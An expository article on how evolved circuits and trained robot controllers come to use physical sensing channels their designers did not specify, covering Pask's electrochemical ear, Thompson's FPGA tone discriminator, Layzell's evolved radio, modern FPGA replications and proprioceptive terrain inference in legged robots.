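# Learned robot controllers and sensing channels their designers did not specify

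## What counts as an unspecified sensing channel

A robot controller is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Some engineers write controllers by hand. Others train them by having a computer try many versions, score how well the robot performs with each, and keep the changes that raise the score. The designer chooses the sensors and how performance is scored, and training determines most of how the controller uses the sensor readings to score well.

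An unspecified sensing channel is a physical path through which a controller gets information about its task that its designer did not mean it to have. Floor vibration, motor heat or electrical interference can provide such information if it reaches the controller and varies with something that matters for the task, and training sometimes produces a controller that relies on it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a circuit that earned its score by amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. A robot that relies on an unspecified channel may work perfectly in the laboratory and fail in another building where the signal is absent, so anyone who buys, certifies or repairs learned controllers has a practical reason to check for one.

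### The control loop and the reward

A robot runs in a loop. Its sensors measure something about the world, and its controller (often called the policy) computes a command from those measurements and any memory of earlier ones. The motors carry out the command, the body moves, the surroundings change, and the sensors measure the result. Cariani (1998) describes causes in this loop as running inward through the sensors and outward through the motors. Diagrams of the loop usually show only the quantities the designer had in mind. The motors of a real robot also drain the battery, warm the joints and shake the frame, and each of these effects can reach a sensor.

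Reinforcement learning, a common way to train a controller, adds a number to the loop. After every action the controller receives a reward, and training tries to raise the sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, set out one of the simplest methods, linear Q-learning. It keeps a list of weights w for each action. To estimate the long-run reward of an action, it multiplies each number in the current observation o by its weight and adds up the results. After each step it corrects the weights of the action just taken:

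w ← w + α · (r + γ · best estimate for the next step − current estimate) · o

α is a small step size. The bracket measures how much better the outcome was than the estimate, and each weight changes in proportion to the bracket multiplied by the corresponding number in o. The update does not depend on where the numbers in o came from. If the third number tends to be large when the outcome beats the estimate, its weight grows, whether the number was large because a wall was near or because the sensor had warmed up. Bigger controllers replace the weighted sum with a neural network and use different update rules, but their inputs are also only numbers.

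Artificial evolution reaches the same result more crudely. Bird, Layzell and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. A program encodes each candidate controller as a string of numbers, tests it and gives it a score, called its fitness. The program then builds the next generation mostly from the fitter strings, changing some numbers at random and swapping stretches between pairs. In intrinsic evolution, the program tests candidates on real hardware. In the circuits that Bird and Layzell discuss, the score depended only on the circuit's behaviour, not on how the circuit produced it.

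### Coupling, dependence and use

A specified input is a signal that the designer has listed as available to the controller, together with the quantity it is meant to measure. A coupling is any physical path by which a quantity in the world can alter the controller's readings, timing or hardware. Every robot has far more couplings than specified inputs, and most of them have no effect of interest.

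A wheeled robot learns to stop at a loading dock at the end of a hall. Its specified inputs are wheel rotation and the output of an accelerometer, which the designer fitted to measure the robot's own braking and speeding up. A pump in the building shakes the floor, which adds a ripple to the accelerometer readings. This physical link is a coupling, and an engineer can confirm it with the controller switched off. The coupling alone does not show that the controller uses the ripple, because training may have left the robot's driving unaffected by it.

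Suppose instead that the robot drives more slowly whenever the pump runs, because the controller responds to the ripple as it would to rough ground. The pump shakes the whole hall evenly, so the ripple carries no information about the dock's position. The robot's behaviour merely depends on the pump, where dependence means that behaviour changes when a physical condition changes.

Now put the pump beside the dock. The shaking grows as the robot approaches, the wheels slip a little and so misreport the distance, and training arrives at a controller that brakes when the ripple reaches a certain strength. It stops closer to the mark than it would on wheel rotation alone. This controller uses the vibration: its actions vary with the information the channel carries, and its reward is higher for it. If somebody moves the pump to the other end of the hall, the robot will stop in the wrong place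 with every listed sensor in good order. (The word "use" implies no awareness or intention. A relation between signal, action and reward is enough.)

A controller can depend on a physical connection without using it to sense anything, and the two are easy to confuse. Layzell found evolved circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with. Bird and Layzell's explanation is that the circuit needed the path to 0 volts that the oscilloscope provided through its 10-megohm impedance. In a simulation, the circuit worked with a plain resistance in place of the oscilloscope. A resistor carries no information about the task, so the circuit was not using the oscilloscope as a sensing channel.

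### How unlisted information gets in

There are four routes: the controller's own hardware, a listed sensor, the timing of the loop, and the surroundings.

A controller's substrate is the hardware it runs on. Every electronic component responds to more than its intended input, and designers normally count this as a defect. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask, quoted in *Glamour muscles* (2023), wrote that if a valve (the vacuum tube of early computers) also responds to temperature or vibration, "it is to this extent a bad valve". Digital electronics systematically keeps such defects from affecting the result. The transistors inside a logic gate are analogue devices, but, as Bird and Layzell explain for programmable chips, designers group them with so much gain that the output quickly goes to one of two extremes. If a warm or noisy gate puts out a slightly wrong voltage, the next gate still treats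 it as a 0 or 1, and the error disappears. A clock also removes the effect of small changes in a gate's speed, because the circuit passes values on only after the voltages have had time to settle.

An ordinary neural-network controller is arithmetic carried out by digital logic gates. Training changes the weights, but no choice of weights can make the result of a multiplication depend on whether a radio transmitter is on. There are small exceptions. For example, parallel processors sometimes add numbers in a varying order, which changes the last digits of the sum, though it is hard to see how training could use this variation. A digital network therefore generally can't use the hardware it runs on as a sensor.

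Bird and Layzell argue that selection can shape a device into a new sensor if the device sits in the physical world, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to a wide range of stimuli. A digital robot meets the first condition, but its logic gates are designed not to meet the other two. Selection can still produce a new sensor in controllers that lack these protections: analogue circuits, circuits without a clock, and devices whose working parts are chemicals or other raw materials.

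A controller trained in simulation cannot learn to use a coupling between a stimulus and a sensor that the simulator leaves out. Bird and colleagues point out that whoever writes a simulator has to model explicitly how each stimulus changes each sensor, and will include only the stimuli that seem relevant. The controller may still depend on an omitted coupling when it moves to a real robot, because a real sensor will deliver readings that the simulator never produced.

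Cross-sensitivity is a sensor's response to a quantity other than the one the designer wants it to measure. For example, a strain gauge's resistance changes when something stretches it, but also when its temperature changes. Manufacturers compensate for such effects but seldom remove them completely. If a gripper's force reading drifts upward as the motor next to it warms, the reading contains a rough record of how hard the arm has been working. Digital arithmetic doesn't prevent this, because the temperature effect is already part of a legitimate input when it reaches the network. For most present-day robots, cross-sensitivity seems the most likely source of an unspecified sensing channel.

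Timing is a less obvious channel. A control program expects fresh readings at fixed intervals. When a camera frame fails to arrive, some programs give the controller the previous frame again, and a controller with memory can detect the repeat because nothing in the picture has moved. If frames drop mainly where a steel rack blocks the wireless link, repeated frames indicate that the rack is close. Delays can also affect the readings, since software that computes speed by dividing distance by the intended interval overstates speed when a reading comes late. Timing can even reveal heat, because a hot processor may slow down and miss its deadlines. These examples are inferred from how control software works and no recorded case supports them, so they deserve less confidence.

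The last route is through the robot's surroundings. A robot's actions leave marks that its sensors may pick up later, so the floor or furniture can serve as a memory. Martin and colleagues formalize this idea by defining an artifact as an observation that guarantees a different observation came earlier, much as a footprint guarantees that someone stepped there. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about what the controller will observe next.

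Martin and colleagues had simulated agents search for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with or without a visible path on the ground. They ran each set-up thirty times, with new random initial weights each time. The agents were neither designed nor rewarded for using the environment as memory. By their criterion, a smaller agent that does at least as well as a larger one has shifted some of its memory into the environment. A linear agent with 16 weights per action and the shortest path in view collected more total reward than an agent with 64 weights and no path. However, a visible shortest path also shows the way to the goal, so some of the gain may come from guidance rather than memory. In another experiment, the path formed as the agent interacted with the environment, which is closer to a robot using its own tyre marks. They found evidence of the effect there too. When they compared different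 fixed paths, the effect appeared with some and not with others.

Designers can also provide external memory deliberately. *Learning Policies with External Memory* gives a learning agent a set of external memory bits, adds them to its observations, and adds actions that change them. When a robot uses a camera to see its own tyre marks, the camera measures light as the designer intended, but the marks also give the robot information about its past that the designer did not specify as an input.

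### Cariani's classification of adaptive devices

Cariani developed the earliest worked-out theory of this. His doctoral dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), distinguishes devices that do not adapt, devices that adapt only their computations, and devices that adapt their connections to the physical world. By 1998 he was dividing machines into four kinds, according to which parts feedback from performance can change. In a fixed device, feedback changes nothing, and the sensors, motors and the mapping between them stay as the designer left them. Most production-line robots are fixed devices. In a device with adaptive coordination, feedback changes the mapping but not the sensors or motors. In a device with adaptive sensing and effecting, it can change those too, and in the fourth kind it can restructure all of the hardware.

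Bird and colleagues compare a robot's possible sensor values and motor settings to the letters of an alphabet. The Khepera, a small research robot, has eight infrared sensors, eight light sensors and two wheels. Each sensor gives one of 1,024 values, and each wheel motor takes one of 81 settings. Through learning, a robot can combine these letters into new words, but only a device that builds or rebuilds its own sensors can add a letter.

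Cariani argues for such a device because computation cannot supply information that a task requires if the features a designer has provided do not contain it. A new independent feature adds a dimension, and two groups of objects that no straight line could separate may then be easy to separate. Normally a person has to notice what is missing and add the sensor. A machine that does this for itself has what Cariani calls "epistemic autonomy" from its designer. In 1998 he knew of only one family of artefacts that qualified, the electrochemical assemblages in which Pask had grown metal threads sensitive to sound. Pask had stated the central idea in 1959. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (2008), quote him on systems that change their relation to the environment by "building sense organs", depending on whether the result brings a reward.

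Cariani presents epistemic autonomy as an advantage, which it is for a designer who does not know what to measure. But it also makes it harder for an inspector to say under which conditions a robot will keep working.

The classification fits today's learned robots imperfectly. Nearly all of them have fixed sensors and a learned mapping, so on a strict reading they cannot acquire a new sense. That reading assumes each sensor responds only to the quantity on its label. A strain gauge that also responds to heat has always combined two quantities in one number, and training may only need to change the mapping to start using the second. Cariani allows for something close to this in what he calls active measurement, where a device gets new information from an unchanged sensor by acting on the world, for instance by poking an object to see whether it moves. Marks left in the surroundings fit that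 description fairly well. A warm gauge or a late frame does not, because the robot can start using it through a change in weights alone, with the same sensors and movements. What a digitally controlled robot can sense therefore depends much more on what its listed sensors physically respond to than on its place in the classification.

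## What evolved circuits did with physics nobody specified

The best records of a machine acquiring a sense that nobody built into it come from a very small number of experiments on hardware without the protections of clocked digital logic. From the 1950s onwards, a few researchers grew or evolved circuits for small laboratory tasks, such as telling two tones apart, and then tried to find out how the circuits worked. They usually published the exact scoring rule and what happened when the temperature, the chip or nearby equipment changed. Later accounts have embellished several of these experiments.

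### Pask's electrochemical ear

In 1958 Gordon Pask demonstrated devices that grew their own wiring. Bird and Layzell describe a dish of ferrous sulphate solution containing small platinum electrodes, connected to a source that could supply only a limited current. Where the current between electrodes was strongest, iron came out of the solution and formed a metal thread. The thread conducted better than the liquid, so later current tended to follow it. A thread that carried no current dissolved again. Each thread grew slender branches in many directions, and most of these dissolved too, leaving the one along the path of greatest current. Because the total current was limited, the threads competed for it, though unstable neighbours sometimes merged. Over time the threads could settle into a stable network.

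To train the device, a person connected some of the electrodes to an output, watched what it did, and raised the current limit when the behaviour was right. More current allowed more growth, but the reward did not determine where new threads grew. Temperature, vibration, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution also affected their growth, so any of these could change the network. A change that brought in more current helped the threads that caused it survive.

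Pask trained one such assemblage in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He grew another that detected magnetism and one that responded to differences in acidity. Bird and Layzell, writing more than forty years later, give no error rates and no count of failed attempts. Their account is decent evidence that such a device can develop a sensitivity to sound, but it gives little indication of how reliably this happens.

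The ear meets the definition of use because its output varied with the tone and it received more current as a result. It would give an inspector little cause for concern, though, because Pask wanted the device to hear, even though he left open which physical structure would do the hearing.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

The most famous experiment used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can set by writing bits into a memory. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a chip with a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each of which computes a simple logic function and exchanges signals with its four neighbours. He evolved the 1,800 bits that configured a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

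An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock, or a resistor and capacitor that charge at a known rate, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses one of the chip's cells in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the slower wave repeats every millisecond, so the circuit had to produce slow behaviour from parts about five orders of magnitude too fast.

The program began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an analogue integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

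fitness = 1/10 · | k₁ · (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ · (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

The constants k₁ and k₂ corrected for a quirk of the measuring equipment. In work before the main experiment, when both were set to 1, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored above zero because the integrator read the two square waves slightly differently. The values Thompson chose imply a difference of about 0.7%, which was enough to trap evolution on useless circuits until he calibrated it away.

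Each new generation kept the fittest string unchanged and filled the other 49 places by recombining good strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit was copying its input, and by 1,400 the best circuit's output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. The behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope at 3,500 generations, and the last stray spikes disappeared around 4,100.

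Thompson then worked out which cells mattered. He first traced every path of wires and cells that could lead to the output, and about half the cells lay on one. Next, a program picked cells at random and clamped each to a constant 0 or 1, keeping the clamp if the score did not fall. Thirty-two cells could not be clamped without lowering the score, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Clamping those in the top-left corner caused stray pulses, or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, whose result no other cell used, degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

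During evolution the chip's case had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. Thompson warmed it to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When hot, the circuit occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment during the 10 kHz tone. When cold, it made the opposite mistake during the 1 kHz tone. These errors occurred because the circuit's only reference for time was the speed of its own components, which varies with temperature. At the normal temperature its output was steady for all frequencies above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz, and heating or cooling shifted these limits until one of them reached a test tone.

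He also loaded the final population onto a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

Popular accounts of this experiment claim more than Thompson reported. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, says that the circuit worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory, exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one chip, and relied on electromagnetic coupling. Thompson found that it worked faultlessly across a range of ten degrees and slightly wrong outside it. He suspected that it would fail on another chip, but in 1996 he reported testing it only on another region of the same chip. Electromagnetic coupling was one of his two guesses.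 *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) says that early evolved circuits came to depend on temperature, humidity and nearness to FM radio stations. Of these, the 1996 experiment tested only temperature.

Thompson's circuit depended on a certain range of temperatures, a certain patch of silicon and some cells it had no wire to, but none of these carried information about which tone was playing. That information came through the input pin, as Thompson intended. Leakage between cells gave the circuit extra parts to compute with, and Bird and Layzell cite a later analysis that attributes its timing to a subtle analogue property, possibly stray capacitance. An inspector would need to record an operating range for such a circuit but would have no hidden signal to look for.

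### The evolved radio

Commercial FPGAs make it hard to study how evolved circuits work. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, objected that researchers cannot choose the chip's basic parts and can probe only a small region of it. His alternative was a circuit board with a triangular grid of analogue switches, where researchers plug in the components they want evolution to use. A PC sets the switches in less than a millisecond. The switches are semiconductor devices with a little capacitance and inductance, so they can also become working parts of a circuit.

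Layzell plugged in ten transistors and tried to evolve an oscillator that ran at 25 kHz without capacitors. Transistors oscillate only under precise electrical conditions, which random wiring almost never produces, and his first attempts, which rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation, failed to get started. He therefore rewarded output amplitude of any kind, including noise. Bird and Layzell give the resulting score:

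fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

Here a is the average amplitude and f the average frequency over 20 samples spanning 2 milliseconds. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady output. The constant k belongs to the circuit that converted frequency into a voltage for the PC to read, and it made the 25 kHz target correspond to 3 volts.

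Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Even these were hard to explain. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected did not oscillate.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their output on an oscilloscope was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory.

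A radio needs an aerial, which is a conductor in which passing radio waves produce a tiny voltage. It also needs an input that draws almost no current, or the voltage collapses before anything can amplify it. The board's printed copper tracks acted as the aerial, and evolution had used a track connected to an open switch as the input. An open switch has an impedance of at least 100 megohms, so it draws almost no current. Because of this, when a person held a hand near the board, the output voltage of many of the non-oscillating circuits rose and stayed up while the person remained there, then fell if the person was earthed. The score did not reward this response, but with a different task, the same arrangement might have become a proximity sensor.

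The formula may explain why a radio scored so highly. If amplitude is measured in volts, an output of 50 millivolts added only 0.05 through the first term. But the frequency converter responded to any signal above 10 millivolts, so a weak signal from the air that looked steady for 2 milliseconds could also add up to 3 through the second term. On this reading, the reward for amplitude preserved crude amplifiers in the early generations, and the reward for frequency then favoured those that picked up a convenient signal.

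The designers had foreseen interference from mains wiring, which surrounds a British laboratory with a 50 Hz hum. A circuit that amplified this hum could be mistaken for an oscillator. The 60 Hz floor removed this option by giving no credit for frequencies at or below that level. It did not exclude signals from PCs, which the designers had not foreseen and whose frequencies were above the floor.

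Bird and Layzell write that it "seems" some of the circuits had amplified radio signals, and the fluctuating output and the hand test fit that explanation well. They do not report switching the PCs off to see whether the signal disappeared, which would have been awkward because a PC also ran the evolution and set the switches. It looks almost certain that the circuits picked up radio signals, but slightly less certain exactly where those signals came from.

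The radio meets the definition of use because its output followed a signal from the surroundings, which raised its score. The radio waves carried a steady frequency, which the circuit was supposed to produce, though they did not provide information about the task in the way an echo provides a robot with information about a wall. The radio is a real case of an unspecified channel, but it differs from a robot that works out its position from the hum of a transformer, and none of these experiments produced anything like that.

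This story has also been exaggerated in retelling. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as an experiment in which evolution built a radio instead of an oscillator, and concludes that wiring, ambient signals, laboratory conditions and even people can become part of an optimizer's environment. The conclusion is reasonable, but the retelling omits that half the runs produced the oscillators Layzell had asked for.

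In two related cases, evolved circuits depended on physical conditions without sensing anything. One is the circuit, described earlier, that needed an oscilloscope as its path to 0 volts. In the other, some evolved oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good laboratory power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. When the researchers loaded the circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if the PC set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell attribute this to a starting condition, such as a stored charge, that the circuit needed and that arose only when the switches closed in one sequence. Unplugging the iron sent a tiny disturbance through the power supply, which was apparently enough to upset that condition.

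### Robots with evolved circuits

The year before the tone discriminator, Thompson evolved a circuit that controlled a real robot. *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* describes a two-wheeled machine, 46 cm across, that had to stay away from the walls of an empty 2.9 by 4.2 metre arena. Its only sensors were two fixed sonars, one pointing left and one right. Both sonars fired together five times a second, and each held its output wire high until the first echo returned, so the length of the pulse gave the distance to the nearest object on that side.

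A conventional design would use timers to turn the sonars' pulses into numbers, a clocked controller to choose a speed for each wheel, and further circuits to turn those speeds into motor pulses. Thompson instead connected the sonars and motors directly to a memory chip that worked as a look-up table. The sonar signals and two fed-back signals selected an entry, which gave the next motor signals. Evolution could set 32 bits of the memory. It also chose the clock's frequency, from about 2 Hz to several kHz, and decided for each signal whether it waited for the clock or passed straight through.

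The score for a run was the average over time of

exp(−k_x · c_x²) + exp(−k_y · c_y²) − s

where c_x and c_y are the robot's distances from the centre of the room in the two directions, and s is 1 when it stands still and 0 otherwise. Each exponential falls from 1 at the centre to 0.1 at a wall. A controller's fitness was the worst of its four runs. With a population of 30, good wall-avoiders appeared after 35 generations.

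Thompson analysed one of the evolved circuits, whose clock ran at 9 Hz, about twice the rate of the sonars. The motor outputs could change only when the clock ticked, but the sonar signals could change at any time, so what the motors did depended partly on whether an echo pulse was high at the tick. A pulse from a more distant wall lasts longer, so a tick is more likely to fall within it. Distance presumably influenced the robot's movements through these probabilities, though Thompson found the overall strategy hard to understand even with the full state diagram.

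Control runs show that this mixture of clocked and unclocked signals mattered. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands report that three runs with every signal clocked failed, while three with every signal unclocked produced recognisable wall-avoiders that performed much worse than the mixed design. Six runs is a small number, but the results were consistent.

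This controller demonstrably exploited continuous time, meaning the exact moment at which a pulse ended relative to a clock tick. Thompson expected finer effects to matter as well, such as the delays inside the chip and what a latch does when its input changes just as the clock ticks, but the control runs do not test for those. The robot sensed the walls only through its two listed sonars, so it acquired no new sense. During training, the circuit and the motors were real, but the wheels spun in the air while a computer calculated where the robot would have gone and generated the sonar signals to match. Draughts, sounds and vibrations in the room therefore carried no information about the simulated walls. The controller also worked well in the real arena, as one would expect if it relied only on the sonars.

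Thompson (1995), in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, used the same robot to see what evolution does with damaged hardware. He inverted each of the 32 memory bits in turn and found that the controller was quite robust. He then made one harmful fault permanent and let evolution continue. Fitness dropped sharply and recovered within 10 generations. A faulty part can in principle become a useful component, since the algorithm has no record of what the part was supposed to do. In this case the new controllers tolerated the fault without using it, though one could not have told this from the recovery alone.

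A more recent robot had hardware closer to that of the evolved radio. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved circuits on a chip with a 16-by-16 array of configurable transistors. The circuits steered a small wheeled robot using six infrared sensors and a deliberately poor camera, and the robot could find a target hidden from most of the arena. They also evolved circuits that worked in several areas of the chip.

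Yet a hidden channel could hardly have paid here either. The transistor chip was real, but during evolution the robot was a simulation. Even afterwards the chip stayed in a computer and exchanged sensor readings and motor commands with the robot over Wi-Fi. A transistor circuit might well pick up radio waves in such a setting, but the waves would say nothing about where the robot was. (The one exception might be electrical noise from the simulating computer itself, if that noise happened to vary with the simulated robot's position. This is far-fetched, though so was the radio.)

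### Replications on modern chips

Work on FPGAs stalled when the manufacturer discontinued the type of chip Thompson had used, which had public documentation of what each configuration bit did. Later manufacturers kept this information secret. Independent programmers made such work possible again by working out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

Whitley and colleagues used this chip to test Thompson's suspicion about moving circuits between devices. They first loaded the same hand-made oscillator, a ring of logic cells with no clock, onto four copies of the chip. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6% between supposedly identical parts. They then evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a set rate and copied it to three other chips. It produced no measurable output on two and ran at a very different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the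 third.

Temperature affected this circuit more than it had Thompson's. At 62 °C the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 volts, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. After refrigeration to 7 °C the circuit did nothing for several minutes, until it warmed up. These effects were large, but they come from a small number of trials, and the chips, task and temperature range all differed from Thompson's. The results support his general point that circuits evolved on one device can become tied to it, but they don't show that his own circuit would have failed on a second chip.

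Whitley and colleagues present their pulse circuit as a reproduction of Thompson's millisecond oscillator, but the comparison is loose because the oscillator in Thompson's robot-controller paper was simulated. He gave 100 simulated logic gates random delays of 1 to 5 nanoseconds and rewarded evenly spaced switching at 1 kHz. In 40 generations the output slowed from 18 MHz to about 4 kHz. When he changed the delays, the evolved circuit behaved like one from the first generation. This is a clearer demonstration of dependence than any done on a real chip, because he knew that only the delays had changed.

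The two experiments also scored circuits differently. Thompson measured the error in the time between switches. Whitley and colleagues counted how often the output rose past 2 volts in one second and rewarded closeness to the target count. Their best circuit reached the maximum score with irregularly spaced dips, and its rate deviated by up to 100 Hz when they measured it again. They offer several possible explanations, including that one second was too short a test. The count also ignored whether the spacing was regular, so, like Layzell's 2-millisecond window, it accepted signals that a person looking at the waveform would have rejected.

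Their attempt to re-evolve the tone discriminator was still under way in 2021. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported an evolved discriminator on the iCE40, using a set-up that could reconfigure the chip over 130 times more often than earlier approaches. This shows that evolution can solve the task on modern hardware, but finding out whether the solution relies on unconnected cells, as Thompson's did, requires a clamping experiment like his.

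The newest work in this line has a more practical aim. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) evolves the logic functions in a network of unclocked gates, aiming to show that this improves performance within a reasonable time, compared with training only the output weights of an unchanged network. It uses a low-cost board whose look-up tables can change while the chip is running. Older methods required a fresh compilation for each change, which could take hours or days. These circuits would be good subjects for a test of physical coupling because they have loops and no clock, the features that made Thompson's circuit so hard to explain.

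### Are the three conditions enough?

Bird and Layzell set three conditions for a new sensor: a place in the physical world, parts with no fixed function, and sensitivity to many kinds of stimulus. Pask's ear and the evolved radio meet all three. Thompson's tone discriminator also meets them, but it developed no new sense. It ran on a real chip, its gates acted as analogue amplifiers in unplanned arrangements, and it responded to heat and to cells it was not wired to. Half the runs on Layzell's board produced ordinary oscillators, even though they had the same transistors and the same PCs nearby as the evolved radio.

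*Evolution in Materio* describes evolving a discriminator for 100 Hz and 5 kHz tones in a piece of material instead of a logic chip. Some attempts failed and at least one succeeded. A material has no assigned functions, so it meets the second condition better than any FPGA. But the tone arrived as an electrical signal, and the task did not reward sensing it any other way.

So the conditions are not sufficient, and the missing one seems to concern the task. The surroundings must contain a signal that raises the score, and using that signal must be easier than doing what the designer had in mind. In Thompson's experiment, the tone was already on the input pin, so a second way of detecting it would have added little. In Layzell's, ten transistors could hardly be made to oscillate, but a signal in the air was close enough to an oscillation. Pask raised the current when his device responded to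 sound, which favored the growth of a sound sensor.

It is harder to say whether all three conditions are necessary, because Bird and Layzell had two positive cases and nobody seems to have removed one condition while keeping the others. The case for the first is strong, because a simulation contains only the stimuli its programmer writes into it. The second is hard to assess, because an inspector has to look at how the circuit runs and not just at how the chip is classified. Thompson's chip was a digital product made of logic gates, and its parts lost their fixed function only because he left out the clock and let evolution connect them in loops.

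## What trained robots are known to extract from their sensors

Most learned robots run on ordinary clocked processors, so information their designers did not specify has to reach them mainly through the sensors they were given. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a neural network can extract more from a joint sensor than its label suggests, and they were usually trying to do so. They have also found robots relying on unwanted cues, mostly visual cues in robots that learned by copying people. A closer parallel to the evolved radio would be a robot that trained on reward and came to use floor vibration, heat or radio noise without its designers' knowledge, but none of the work below describes one.

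### Terrain and load from leg movements

Roboticists call a walking robot "blind" if it has no camera or laser scanner to look at the ground. It still has proprioception, the sensing of its own body. Encoders measure the joint angles, and an inertial measurement unit measures the body's acceleration and rotation. Terrain affects these measurements indirectly. For example, if the controller commands a leg to swing forward and the leg stops short, something is probably in the way. Readings taken over about a second are much less ambiguous than a single reading.

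In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues built a controller for the four-legged ANYmal robot. They first trained a network on reward alone, with a history of proprioceptive readings as its input, but it failed to learn in a reasonable time. They then used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a "teacher" controller, whose inputs included the exact shape of the terrain and the contact state of each foot. A "student" controller, which had only the real robot's sensors, learned from the teacher.

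The student controller could handle a 16.8 cm step, although the robot's front feet rise only about 13 cm when it walks on flat ground. When a front foot caught on the step, the robot lifted it higher, to as much as 22.5 cm, and continued. Nobody had specified this reflex, and it also appeared when an obstacle struck the shin, which a contact sensor in the foot would not have detected. With a 10 kg load, which the simulator had never included, the robot still crossed steps of up to 13.4 cm. It also walked through mud and snow after training only on rigid ground.

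As a rule, a controller trained in simulation cannot learn to use a coupling the simulator leaves out, but it can respond to an unsimulated condition that produces readings similar to those it was trained on. The simulator had no mud, for example, but it did include legs that moved less than commanded, and mud presumably produces similar readings. A list of what the simulator contained therefore understates what the controller will respond to.

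A year later Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, made the inference more explicit. Their simulator described each situation with 17 numbers, e, covering such things as ground friction, payload and motor strength. One network compressed these into eight numbers, z, and a walking controller used z together with the robot's current state and previous action. Both networks trained on reward. Since a real robot has no access to e, another network φ learned to estimate z from the last 50 time steps, or half a second:

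ẑ = φ(recent states and actions), trained to minimise ‖ẑ − z‖²

A learned controller can infer properties such as friction and load because they affect the difference between the movement it commands and the movement it gets. With such a controller, the small Unitree A1 robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure in the trials. It also succeeded in 70% of trials on steps along a hiking trail, though its training included no stairs.

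The eight numbers in ẑ encode how the robot's behaviour should change rather than measuring friction, load and so on separately, so two physical causes that call for the same correction may produce similar values. For example, Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength between 90% and 110% of normal. A hot motor or a low battery can also reduce torque, and either could alter ẑ without being simulated, because the simulator already includes weak motors. Heat could therefore influence how a robot walks even if it has no thermometer, though this is an inference from how the method works, and they did not test it.

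Both projects used reward to train a controller that received the hidden quantities as inputs, then trained another network to recover the missing information from the sensor history. Kumar and colleagues also tried feeding the history straight into the walking controller, which produced unnatural gaits and poor performance in simulation. Reward alone therefore seems to be a weak way to teach difficult inferences, at least with those networks and training budgets. But it can be enough. *SleepWalking* (2026) describes an earlier two-legged robot that climbed real stairs using only proprioception, after reinforcement learning on randomised simulated stairs and without an explicit model of the terrain.

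Learned controllers now routinely infer properties of the robot and its surroundings from sensor data. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) cites earlier networks that infer ground friction, the robot's mass and its body velocity, and presents separate policies trained for different terrains. *SleepWalking* reviews later designs, including an estimator that extracts a compact description of the terrain from proprioceptive history and passes it to the controller along with an estimate of the robot's speed.

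None of this counts as an unspecified channel, because the designers gave the controller a history of readings so that it could extract information about the ground. They just didn't decide in advance which regularities it would pick up.

### Touch from joint torques

Many newer robot arms measure the torque, or twisting force, at every joint. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robot learning with touch and force, points out that contact anywhere along the arm appears in these readings. A push on the hand twists the joints between the hand and the base, whereas a push on the upper arm leaves the wrist joints alone. In the usual notation,

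τ_contact = Jᵀ F

where F is the force, and the matrix J depends on the joint angles and on where the push lands. The pattern of torques therefore carries information about the location. Gravity and the arm's own motion add torques as well, and an engineer needs an accurate model of the arm to subtract them.

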